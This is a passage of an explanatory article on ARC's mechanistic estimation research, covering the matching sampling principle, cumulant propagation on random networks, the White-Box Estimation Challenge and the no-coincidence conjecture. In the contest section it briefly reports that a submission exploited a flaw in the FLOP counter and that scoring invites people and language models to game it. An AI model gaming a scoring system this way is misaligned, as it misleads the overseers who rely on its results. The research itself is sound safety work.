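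If the principle holds for every architecture, however, it nearly covers these methods already. Any sampler that is right on average can itself be treated as the computation, with its random bits as the input x. Its average output is the number one wants, and its variance is its mean squared error. Matching a single sample of this computation therefore means doing at least as well as the sampler in the same time. ARC removes the tolerance from the principle in a similar way, by bundling m runs of a network into one larger computation that outputs their average. The variance of the output falls to σ²/m, so matching one run of the bundle amounts to matching m runs of the original. This reduction isn't quite complete, because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and here one estimator has to work for every m.

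In the most demanding special case, the architecture is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The parameters θ are then the program, which ARC stops after a million steps to avoid problems with running time. The principle then means that one estimator can handle every program, given a suitable explanation of each. Finding such an estimator would establish the principle for every other architecture, because a network with parameters θ can be written as a program that is longer than θ by only a constant.

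ARC also considers a version with no explanation, in which the program is the random context c. Every program of a given length then has some probability of being drawn, so the estimator's error has to shrink to zero on all of them as the tolerance shrinks to zero. Trying every input achieves this given enough time, but it is hard to match sampling along the way, averaged over all programs. ARC thinks this would probably take a systematic search for structure. It calls the claim "arguably bold".

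So far the principle has held up best where there is no learned structure to explain. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* estimates, for example, what fraction of all true-or-false assignments satisfies a random k-CNF formula, a list of clauses that each require at least one of k simple conditions to hold. The estimator multiplies in one clause at a time. After each step it simplifies its running description of the product, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final average. The method roughly matches sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on this problem and on one about random half-spaces. It falls further short of sampling on the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones (the permanent is a sum of products, like the determinant but without minus signs). In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports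 estimates that beat sampling in theory and in practice for wide neural networks with random weights.

### The stronger conjecture and its counterexample

In a note of 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, described an attempt to find a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". They had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than random sampling, by enough to make its cumulative squared error finite. For sampling this quantity is infinite. One can see why by adding up the squared errors of sampling with one run, two runs, three runs and so on:

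σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …).

The sum grows without limit, but only as fast as the logarithm of the largest budget. An estimator's errors have to shrink a little faster than 1/N to keep the sum finite, a speedup that Hilton and colleagues describe as logarithmic. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so even at a million runs the gain is modest compared with the trillionfold savings in ARC's example of rare events.

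The conjecture interested ARC because strictly outperforming sampling is a purely formal property, and AI systems are much better at working with formal properties than with informal terms like "mechanistic". If every problem had a mechanistic estimator that strictly beat sampling, searching for algorithms that strictly beat sampling might have been enough to find mechanistic estimators.

ARC did find estimators with the speedup in three cases. The first two estimate the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula and the value of a contraction of random tensors, which multiplies arrays of numbers together and sums over their shared indices. The third estimates the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operators, and its speedup holds even for the worst choice of operators.

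After about six months of work, ARC was about to release a paper on these results when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture and a proof that the counterexample works. The model was part of a direct collaboration between the two organizations. ARC verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean.

According to a summary by the model GPT-6 Astra, the counterexample is a computation with B layers, where B is large, and each layer maps each of B possible states to a random state. The input determines the starting state, and the output is +1 or −1 depending on which half of the states contains the final one. Following one path through all the layers takes B steps. But paths through random maps tend to meet, and two paths that meet at the same layer stay together from then on. An algorithm can therefore store stretches of path in advance, follow the desired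 path until it meets a stored one, and jump to the end of that stretch. This shortcut takes on the order of B^(4/5) batches of lookups, and its probability of failure shrinks faster than 1/B.

The counterexample disproves only a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an algorithm looks up. Extending it to ordinary computing time may require assuming that some problem is hard to compute. ARC therefore regards its main conjecture as very likely false, though not yet disproved.

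Even a true conjecture would have been an imperfect substitute for a definition, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random points with evenly spread ones, often achieve the same strict speedup without being mechanistic. As *Error in Monte Carlo, quasi-error in Quasi-Monte Carlo* sets out, the expected squared error of ordinary Monte Carlo falls only as 1/N. For the average of x² between 0 and 1, the midpoints of 100 equal intervals give an error of about 0.000008, whereas 100 random points typically give an error of about 0.03. The even spacing helps because x² is smooth. But the method relies on the function behaving between the points as it does at them, so it would fail on a function that oscillates in step with the grid.

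The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since an estimator can match sampling at every budget without beating it by a logarithmic factor. Hilton and colleagues think that it exposes a fundamental obstacle to the stronger conjecture, but is only a small piece of evidence against the principle and ARC's overall agenda. It is stronger evidence against finding a simple formal stand-in for the principle. It also casts doubt on a bolder claim Christiano made in *Returning to ARC*, before the note appeared, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on all problems. If "faster" means by the margin the conjecture required, this claim is now very likely false.

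ARC spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture. It now calls this a strategic mistake that it should have recognized beforehand, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. It has since put more effort into conceptual work. The part of the principle that most needs this work is the word "mechanistic", which the stronger conjecture was meant to replace. A counterexample could refute that conjecture because finite cumulative error is an exact property. Refuting the principle itself would require proving that no mechanistic estimator matches sampling on some computation, and nobody can prove this while "mechanistic" has only a working definition.

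## Tests of the baseline on random neural networks

Particular estimators are easier to test than the general principle, because anyone can compare their errors with those of sampling. The Alignment Research Center has done this most thoroughly for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a simple neural network that alternates matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training starts, so a method meant to follow a network through training has to work on random weights first.

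### Two layers by hand

The smallest case is a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent standard normal variables (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1). If its weights are 3 and 4, the neuron first forms the sum z = 3x₁ + 4x₂. This sum is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which turns negative values into zero. For a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of the ReLU is σ/√(2π), so this neuron's average output is

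5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99.

Running the neuron on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.03, while the calculation is exact and doesn't run the neuron.

The second layer is harder to estimate. Suppose another neuron in the first layer has the weights 4 and −3. Its sum is uncorrelated with the first neuron's, since 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, and for normal variables this means that the two are independent. The neurons' outputs, a and b, each have a mean of 1.99 and a variance of 8.52. A neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a − b). The difference a − b has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.13, so if it were normal, the average output would be 4.13/√(2π), or about 1.65. The true average is 5/(2√π), or about 1.41. The estimate is 17 percent too high because a − b is not normal. For example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both neurons output 0.

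One can correct for this with the fourth cumulant, κ₄, which for a variable with mean 0 is E[z⁴] − 3σ⁴. It is zero for a normal variable. When the distribution is symmetric, as here, the first correction multiplies the estimate by

1 − κ₄/(24σ⁴).

Here κ₄/σ⁴ is about 1.20, so the correction lowers the estimate to 1.56 and removes about a third of the error. The correction matters much less in a wide network. If the neuron added 128 such outputs and subtracted another 128, all independent, κ₄/σ⁴ would be 128 times smaller, and the uncorrected estimate would be off by only about 0.04 percent.

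### Cumulant propagation

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry out this kind of calculation for whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method, cumulant propagation, describes the distribution of values in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the covariances, and the higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal.

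Cumulant propagation directly applies the presumption of independence, which for two variables means setting their covariance to zero. It extends this to higher orders by keeping the cumulants up to some order K and presuming that the rest are zero. The 2022 paper on heuristic arguments had already introduced the method for arithmetic circuits.

The calculation starts from the inputs, which are independent standard normal variables. Their covariance matrix is the identity, and all their other cumulants are zero. At each matrix multiplication, the new cumulants can be calculated exactly from the old ones. For instance, a weight matrix W turns a covariance matrix C into WCWᵀ, and third-order cumulants change similarly, with three copies of W. This step gave the first neuron above its variance of 25.

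The nonlinear function has to be approximated, so Wu and colleagues expand it in Hermite polynomials, which suit normal variables, and keep only the first terms. For two ReLU neurons whose sums have mean 0, the leading term estimates the covariance of the outputs as a quarter of the covariance of the sums. If the sums have a correlation of 1/16, which is typical at a width of 256 neurons per layer, this estimate is off by about 2 percent. After the last layer, the algorithm returns the means.

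The same shortcut fails for the variance of a single neuron. With a sum of variance 25, it gives an output variance of 6.25 instead of 8.52, and widening the network doesn't help, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately, by expanding powers of the nonlinear function as well. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes the next order of cumulants. (For K = 1 it is the total of the variances.)

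To see whether these two refinements were necessary, Wu and colleagues removed them and ran the algorithm at increasing widths. With the refinements, the squared error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ once the width n was large, but it stopped shrinking without them. Their error analysis had predicted both results.

### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with random weights. Both assume a fixed number of hidden layers, a polynomial as the nonlinear function, and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network gets wider, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Sampling takes 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each, or about n²/ε² steps in all.

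The first theorem shows that a version of cumulant propagation achieves a squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights, in at most about n²/ε² steps, which matches sampling up to a constant factor. The second theorem shows that when ε² is at most of order 1/n², a faster version takes only about n/ε² steps, n times fewer than sampling.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps. Sampling needs nᴷ runs, or nᴷ⁺² steps, to reach the same error, so the basic algorithm is n times faster at exactly this tolerance. But K has to be a whole number, so an error just below 1/nᴷ requires all the cumulants of the next order. Tracking them takes n times as long, which cancels the advantage. The faster version stores the largest set of cumulants in factored form, which saves a factor of n whenever K is at least 3.

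The theorems treat depth as a constant, so they show that cumulant propagation does better at any given depth if the network is wide enough, but they don't show how wide it must be. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the network's output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. If they are right, this bound depends on how deep the network is relative to its width.

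### Experiments at width 256

The theorems don't strictly cover the ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues used it in most of their experiments. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs, far more than any estimator's compute budget allowed. They then compared the estimators' squared errors at equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications.

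At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100 for most settings. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, although the theorems imply that it would beat sampling again at a greater width. Tracking more orders of cumulants also sometimes made the estimates worse in narrow networks. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs evenly, and it improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

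The comparison is based on the number of operations rather than running time. In the existing code, a small share of the algorithm's operations takes most of its running time. Wu and colleagues expect that better programming could fix this.

### Rare events and training

The advantage should be greatest for rare events. The sum in the first neuron above has a standard deviation of 5, so the probability that it exceeds 25 is that of a normal variable landing more than five standard deviations above its mean, about 3 × 10⁻⁷. One can look this up in a table, whereas random sampling would need about 3.5 million runs on average to produce the event once.

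In a 2025 paper, Wu and Hilton studied several methods, some of them mechanistic, for low probability estimation, which means estimating probabilities too small for sampling. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on this problem with networks of width 256. They replaced the last nonlinear function with one that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Tracking cumulants up to third order took as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, about two in a million. It remained better than sampling and three other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

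Because this test measures relative error, an estimator can't do well by always returning zero. The test is the best evidence so far that a mechanistic estimator can be useful for ARC's purpose. But the rare event was a large value in a random, untrained network, whereas ARC worries about failures caused by what a network has learned.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss (a score for how badly the network is doing), measured on sampled inputs. They instead trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16 by adjusting the student's weights to reduce a mechanistic estimate of the loss. This method, which they call mechanistic distillation, worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the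 student's weights stop being random.

ARC is interested in this kind of training because it could help prevent rare disasters. If a dangerous event never occurs among the sampled inputs, ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. With a good estimate of the event's probability, training could lower that probability even if the event had never happened.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

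ARC's own experiments leave open whether someone else could sample more cleverly. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants submit programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average outputs of its last layer within a fixed budget of FLOPs. A program's score is its squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget it used, with a minimum set for that fraction, and lower scores are better. Plain sampling scores about the same whether it uses all or half of its budget, because halving the number of runs doubles the squared error.

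The contest allows both "white-box" methods, which use a network's weights, and black-box methods, which only run the network. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says it strongly expects that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely, but acknowledges that its own methods break down as networks get deeper.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) gives the terms of the first prize round, which opened on 18 June. The networks had width 256 and depth 32, four times the depth used in the warm-up round, and the budget allowed about 65,000 runs. This was a hard test for cumulant propagation, which had already had trouble with eight layers at that width.

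AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The participants' write-ups give more detail, and jamesrahenry surveyed them with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026).

The successful write-ups describe sampling that uses much knowledge of the network. For example, doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so one can average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several participants independently chose the same set of 66,048 directions, spread very evenly over the sphere. skye_nygaard (2026) reported that a program based on these directions had a squared error 2.7 times smaller than plain sampling's while using 64 percent of the budget, which made its score 4.2 times better. Others also skipped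 neurons that almost always output zero, or arranged the multiplications to reduce computation.

One participant proved that, for an idealized, infinitely wide network of depth 32, no fixed set of up to 66,048 nonnegatively weighted directions, however evenly spread, can improve on the popular set by more than about 0.02 percent.

The mechanistic entries did worse. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one that builds on the method of Wu and colleagues. Its score was about 2.6 times worse than that of plain sampling. The team entered a different program to compete on score, which samples evenly spread directions and then corrects the result using a cumulant calculation for the first nine layers. The team reports that this correction reduced the squared error by about 18 percent.

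Other participants investigated why the estimates get so much worse with depth. The estimator adds a small error at each layer when it simplifies the distribution, and one participant found that errors in the means accumulate because later layers neither damp nor amplify them. Another replaced the estimated means and covariances with the true ones at every layer, and the resulting estimates would have placed about fifth on the leaderboard. Means and covariances therefore contain enough information for a good estimate at this depth, and the difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers.

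### The unpublished entries

The write-ups describe only some of the entries. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of the survey, mentions a participant who counted 864 submissions with better scores than their own, almost all undocumented. Prizes for scores gave contestants a reason to keep their methods secret. At the end of Phase 1, the leading entry on the public board scored about 35 times better than plain sampling and five times better than the best entry with a write-up. jamesrahenry thought the leading entry's use of computing resembled that of the evenly spread samplers, but nobody outside the leading team could check this.

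Two entries with even better scores disappeared from the public board after a final rescoring, and nobody explained how they had worked. Another participant disclosed that one of their submissions had benefited from a fault in the program that counts FLOPs, which missed some additions. ARC had warned that this program could be hacked. A numerical score lets people compare very different methods, but it also gives people and language models a reason to exploit the scoring. To guard against some of this, AIcrowd decides the prizes by running each team's chosen program on networks that nobody has seen.

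### Wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, ARC and AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowered the conjectured error bound for third-order cumulant propagation by a factor of 8³, or 512. The budget was again enough for about 65,000 runs.

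In September, before submissions closed on 17 October, a participant called 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a cumulant-propagation program, then in about tenth place, scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. The published third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the whole budget at this size. 504aldo cut this to a quarter of the budget, mainly by storing the cumulants more compactly.

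| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁸, lower is better) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| **Phase 1: width 256, depth 32** | | |
| Plain sampling | 65 | 1 |
| Mechanistic entry by Team Puffi | 165 | 2.6 times worse |
| Evenly spread directions, skye_nygaard | 15.5 | 4.2 times better |
| Evenly spread directions with a cumulant correction | 9.1 | 7 times better |
| Leader of the public board (unpublished method) | 1.8 | 35 times better |
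| **Phase 2: width 1,024, depth 16** | | |
| Plain sampling | 120 | 1 |
| ARC's example program, using means and covariances | 39 | 3 times better |
| Cumulant propagation by 504aldo | 0.54 | about 220 times better |

The scores in this table come from the public part of the contest, not the final private runs, and participants wrote most of the method descriptions themselves. The scores still suggest that 504aldo's Phase 2 program would beat a stronger baseline than plain sampling. Even if refined sampling improved on plain sampling by a factor of 35 in Phase 2, as the leader of Phase 1 did, it would remain about six times worse than 504aldo's program.

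The outcome therefore depends heavily on the shape of the network. In a separate comparison, jamesrahenry tested a simple analytic estimator against plain sampling at seven depths and five widths. Sampling began to outperform the estimator before a depth of 24 layers at a width of 64, but not until a depth of about 48 or more at a width of 1,024. The two were about equal at the shape used in Phase 1. But this comparison used only about twice as many sampling runs as there are neurons in a layer, or 512 runs at width 256, while the contest allowed about 65,000.

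The size of the budget matters because sampling keeps improving with more runs, while a calculation that stops at a fixed order has an error that more computing can't reduce. One participant in Phase 1 combined sampling with an analytic estimate and found that with 64 times the budget, the best weight for the analytic estimate was zero. The matching sampling principle requires an estimator to do as well as sampling at every budget. Wu and colleagues list as open problems whether any mechanistic estimator can do this on random networks as the depth grows without limit, or on networks of a fixed width as the tolerance shrinks to zero.

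### What the contest measured

Phase 1 shows that the mechanistic methods known in the summer of 2026 could lose to plain sampling and lose badly to refined sampling. ARC can't dismiss the refined sampling entries as an unfair comparison, because the matching sampling principle also covers refined sampling when the sampler is right on average. The results don't refute ARC's expectation about the best possible algorithms, since a contest shows only what people have found so far. But for this one kind of network, the pattern of results in Phase 1 was a clear failure, and it took about six weeks to establish, whereas nonmonotonic logic had no comparable test in its first ten years.

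A good score is weaker evidence that an estimator works by the kind of explanation ARC wants. Tracking all the fourth-order cumulants took too much computation, so 504aldo's program replaces most of them with multiples of the covariances, using factors from a table that 504aldo fitted to eight public networks. This roughly halved the error, but 504aldo says why it works is an open question. The program assumes that a pattern found in eight networks will hold in others, and ARC forbids a mechanistic estimator to generalize in much the same way from some inputs to others. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

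The Alignment Research Center (ARC) anticipated this problem. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC set aside separate prizes, $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improves its understanding. According to the guidelines, ARC is less interested in fitted constants, heavy use of sampling and opaque code written by language models. It awards these prizes at its own discretion, so although the contest has an exact measure of accuracy, people still have to judge whether a method is mechanistic.

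## Average-case guarantees in place of worst-case ones

The theorems about random networks bound an estimator's squared error averaged over the weights, so the estimator can still be badly wrong for an unlucky draw of the weights. Researchers in nonmonotonic logic had no similar allowance for large errors in individual cases.

In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that even in propositional default logic, which has no variables or quantifiers, deciding whether some extension contains a given conclusion is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Roughly, even a program that could instantly test whether a set of sentences is consistent would have to search through exponentially many combinations of defaults. This worst-case result leaves open how hard typical sets of defaults are. Answer-set programming works well on many practical problems despite similar worst-case results.

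Researchers also applied a worst-case standard to correctness. They treated a single odd example, such as the shooting of Fred, as a refutation of a formalism. Accepting formalisms that were right in most cases would have required a distribution of commonsense problems to define "most", and nobody had one.

In the worst case, ARC's problem is no easier than Gottlob's. A 1991 theorem by Seinosuke Toda implies that anyone who could quickly count the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 could also quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. ARC's problem becomes tractable only because ARC asks for approximate answers that are good on average.

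### Permanents, half-spaces and formulas

The simplest example is the permanent of an n × n matrix. There are n! ways to choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column. The permanent is the sum, over all these choices, of the product of the chosen entries. Computing it exactly is #P-hard in the worst case, even if every entry is +1 or −1.

Now suppose the signs are random. The permanent divided by n! is the average product. Each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and any two are uncorrelated because each contains entries that the other lacks. Their average therefore has a mean square of 1/n!, which is the mean squared error of an estimator that always returns 0. Estimating the average from N randomly sampled products gives a mean squared error of about 1/N, so sampling would need about n! products to match that. For a 20 × 20 matrix, n! is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. With more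 computation, the estimator can calculate some of the products and count the rest as 0.

The same estimator fails completely on the matrix whose entries are all +1, where the average product is 1 but the estimate is still 0. But this is one of 2⁴⁰⁰ matrices, so it hardly affects the average error.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this case trivial. Matrices of random zeros and ones are harder because products that share entries tend to be 1 together. ARC had also hoped to find estimators for other problems by identifying independent contributions to the answer. The December 2026 counterexample made Hilton and colleagues less hopeful about their planned approach to doing this.

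Half-spaces take more work. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Given k random unit vectors v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions, ARC estimates the probability that a random vector x has a nonnegative dot product with all of them. This is also the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer ReLU network are active. Let hₜ(x) be 1 if x passes the t-th test and 0 if it fails. The estimator works as follows:

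1. Start with the constant function 1.
2. Multiply the current function by h₁, and replace the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d, measured by mean squared error.
3. Do the same with h₂, h₃ and so on, and return the exact average of the last polynomial.

The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is no more than the number of samples that the budget allows. For two half-spaces and d = 1, one can do the calculation by hand. If x has independent standard normal entries, the best linear approximation to h₁ is

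1/2 + (v₁ · x)/√(2π).

Multiplying this by h₂ and averaging gives an estimate of 1/4 + ρ/(2π), where ρ is the dot product of v₁ and v₂. The true probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). In 100 dimensions, ρ is typically about 0.1 in size, so the estimate is off by about 0.00003. Ten thousand random samples would typically give an error of about 0.004. But if the two half-spaces are identical, ρ is 1, and the estimate is 0.41 when the true probability is 0.5.

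Dropping the higher-degree terms is safe because the half-spaces are random. There are on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ independent polynomials of degree d + 1, and the remaining half-spaces have no preferred direction, so they are no more likely to line up with one of these polynomials than with another. Any one polynomial therefore has an expected squared effect of only about 1/nᵈ⁺¹, which is below the error of sampling. An adversary who chose the half-spaces could line them up with the terms the estimator dropped.

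The calculation also has to be fast. Finding each polynomial by ordinary regression takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples, which is too slow. ARC avoided this by using Hermite polynomials, which made the running time proportional to the number of samples, apart from logarithmic factors.

The same scheme applies to random formulas. A clause such as "a or b or c" is true for 7/8 of all assignments, so the first estimate of the fraction that satisfy all m clauses is (7/8)ᵐ. This estimate needs correcting when clauses share variables. For example, "a or b or c" and "not-a or b or c" are true together for 6/8 of assignments, or 0.75, whereas independence would give 49/64, or about 0.77.

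Winer found a second method for formulas that needs less randomness. A clause can be written as a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of ±1-valued variables. The method allows nonzero coefficients of any size, provided that there are few of them and their signs are random. This is partway to a worst-case guarantee, whereas ARC's other methods mostly need a highly symmetric distribution.

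### Networks that are not random

An obvious objection to average-case guarantees is that useful networks get their weights from training rather than a random draw, and no one can write down the distribution that training produces. Hilton expects trained networks, the "inductive step" of ARC's plan, to be much harder than random ones.

The problem is open even for half-spaces if their vectors come from a normal distribution with arbitrary covariances or from a learning algorithm. ARC has studied one mixed case, a network with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and arbitrary second-layer weights. The estimator must be accurate for every choice of the second layer, on average over the first. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the method drops high-order cumulants, and a bad choice of the second layer can make those the largest. Its alternative is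 to include the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network in the explanation, and to calculate the cumulants from them. The coefficients fit in the explanation if the hidden layer is wide enough, but in November 2025 ARC was still looking for a fast way to calculate the cumulants.

ARC's more general reply resembles an idea that Terence Tao described in 2007. In several areas of mathematics, mathematicians can split an arbitrary object into a structured part, which has a short description, and a remainder that behaves as if random. An object that is very unusual in one family may then be a typical member of a smaller one.

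In a 20 × 20 matrix where each entry is the product of a sign assigned to its row and a sign assigned to its column, every product in the permanent uses each of the 40 signs exactly once. All the products are therefore equal, and their average is +1 or −1 instead of roughly 0. Such an average would be very unlikely for a matrix chosen at random from all 2⁴⁰⁰ sign matrices, since only 2³⁹ of them have this form, but it is normal for matrices built from 40 signs in this way. Anyone who knows that the matrix was built this way can find the average by multiplying the 40 signs together.

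In his account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, Winer describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones and connects it with a measure called sophistication. In one version of the plan, the explanation is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the network's parameters. An estimator designed for programs that can't be shortened then works on the explanation instead of the original network. The hope is that any structure that would make the average-case estimator wrong also allows a shorter description, as it does for the matrix.

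If this is right, an average-case method for any architecture that can carry out arbitrary computations would be a big step towards the full matching sampling principle. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are one such architecture. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because interesting structure is far more likely to arise in them by chance.

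The matrix is an easy case because we can tell from its construction which family it belongs to. A trained network comes with no such information, and someone could even scramble a network so that nobody could recover its structure from the weights. Winer says that good toy examples would be a major success for this part of the agenda, and that continued failure to find any would be a "huge red flag".

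### The no-coincidence principle

This reply assumes that whenever a computation departs from the average-case estimate, there is some structure to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a general no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any other proportion. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent, they would expect an explanation.

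The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but the proof known in 2025 assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, turns a restricted version of Gowers's principle into an exact conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates always send different inputs to different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that

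- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned bits, applying a function chosen uniformly from the 8! reversible functions on three bits.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of them has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore about

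(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The real share of circuits with the property is far higher, because some have it for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the n final zeros into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has it for a reason that fits into a short string.

ARC rejected two simpler versions of the conjecture. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. But many deep random circuits output the same value on nearly every input, so this is unsurprising, and a verifier could check it without advice by trying a few inputs. The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs doesn't help with these, but random circuits of this kind don't behave like random functions, whereas random reversible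 circuits do, as far as anyone knows. Hilton said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if P(C) turned out not to be rare.

Only the conjecture's second condition is average-case. The first covers every circuit with the property, including any that an adversary designed. The conjecture therefore applies to circuits that were not drawn at random, and uses random circuits only to define what counts as surprising.

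The 99 percent matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, for instance, that every formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. To see the connection, suppose D is any circuit with one output bit. We can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when D outputs 1 and flips them all when D outputs 0. This new circuit has the property P exactly when D never outputs 1, and NP = coNP would guarantee a short proof of that whenever it is true.

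Another reason the verifier has to make some mistakes is that some circuits have the property purely by luck. Suppose that a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are only 2ⁿ cases, each with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of ending in zeros, so the chance that the property holds is about 1/e, or 37 percent. A verifier that accepts all the circuits of this kind that have the property must probably also accept those that lack it, since the only thing to point out is that the first n bits don't matter, which is true of both.

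*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* considers a weaker form of the conjecture, in which V must reject 99 percent of the circuits that lack the property. Under an extra assumption called Reduction-Regularity, this weaker form implies that for any fixed share below 100 percent, some verifier can reject that share of these circuits.

### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace reversible circuits. They needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and found that this requires a nonlinear function whose average over a standard normal variable is zero.

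The ReLU fails this test. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the correlation between their values in a very wide random network is about 0.32 after one application of the ReLU, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with further applications. The outputs of a ReLU network for different inputs therefore become more alike as the network gets deeper, and a regularity in them may be no coincidence. With tanh, or with a ReLU shifted down by 1/√(2π), the correlations shrink towards zero instead.

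Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture is about random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, n neurons per layer and depth proportional to log n. A network C has the property P(C) if none of the 2ⁿ inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. As in ARC's version, the conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier accepts short advice for every network with the property and none for 99 percent of random networks.

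As stated, this version has a counting problem. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs behave as if independent, about 37 percent of random networks have no such input and therefore have the property. A verifier can't accept all of these and still reject 99 percent of random networks. Looking only at the first n/2 outputs could fix this. The expected number of inputs that make all of those outputs negative is 2^(n/2), and the probability that there are none falls to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

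Another weakness is harder to repair. The dependence between the outputs of random reversible circuits is exponentially small, but Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation from physics to show only that it is polynomially small for their networks. Making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide networks. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

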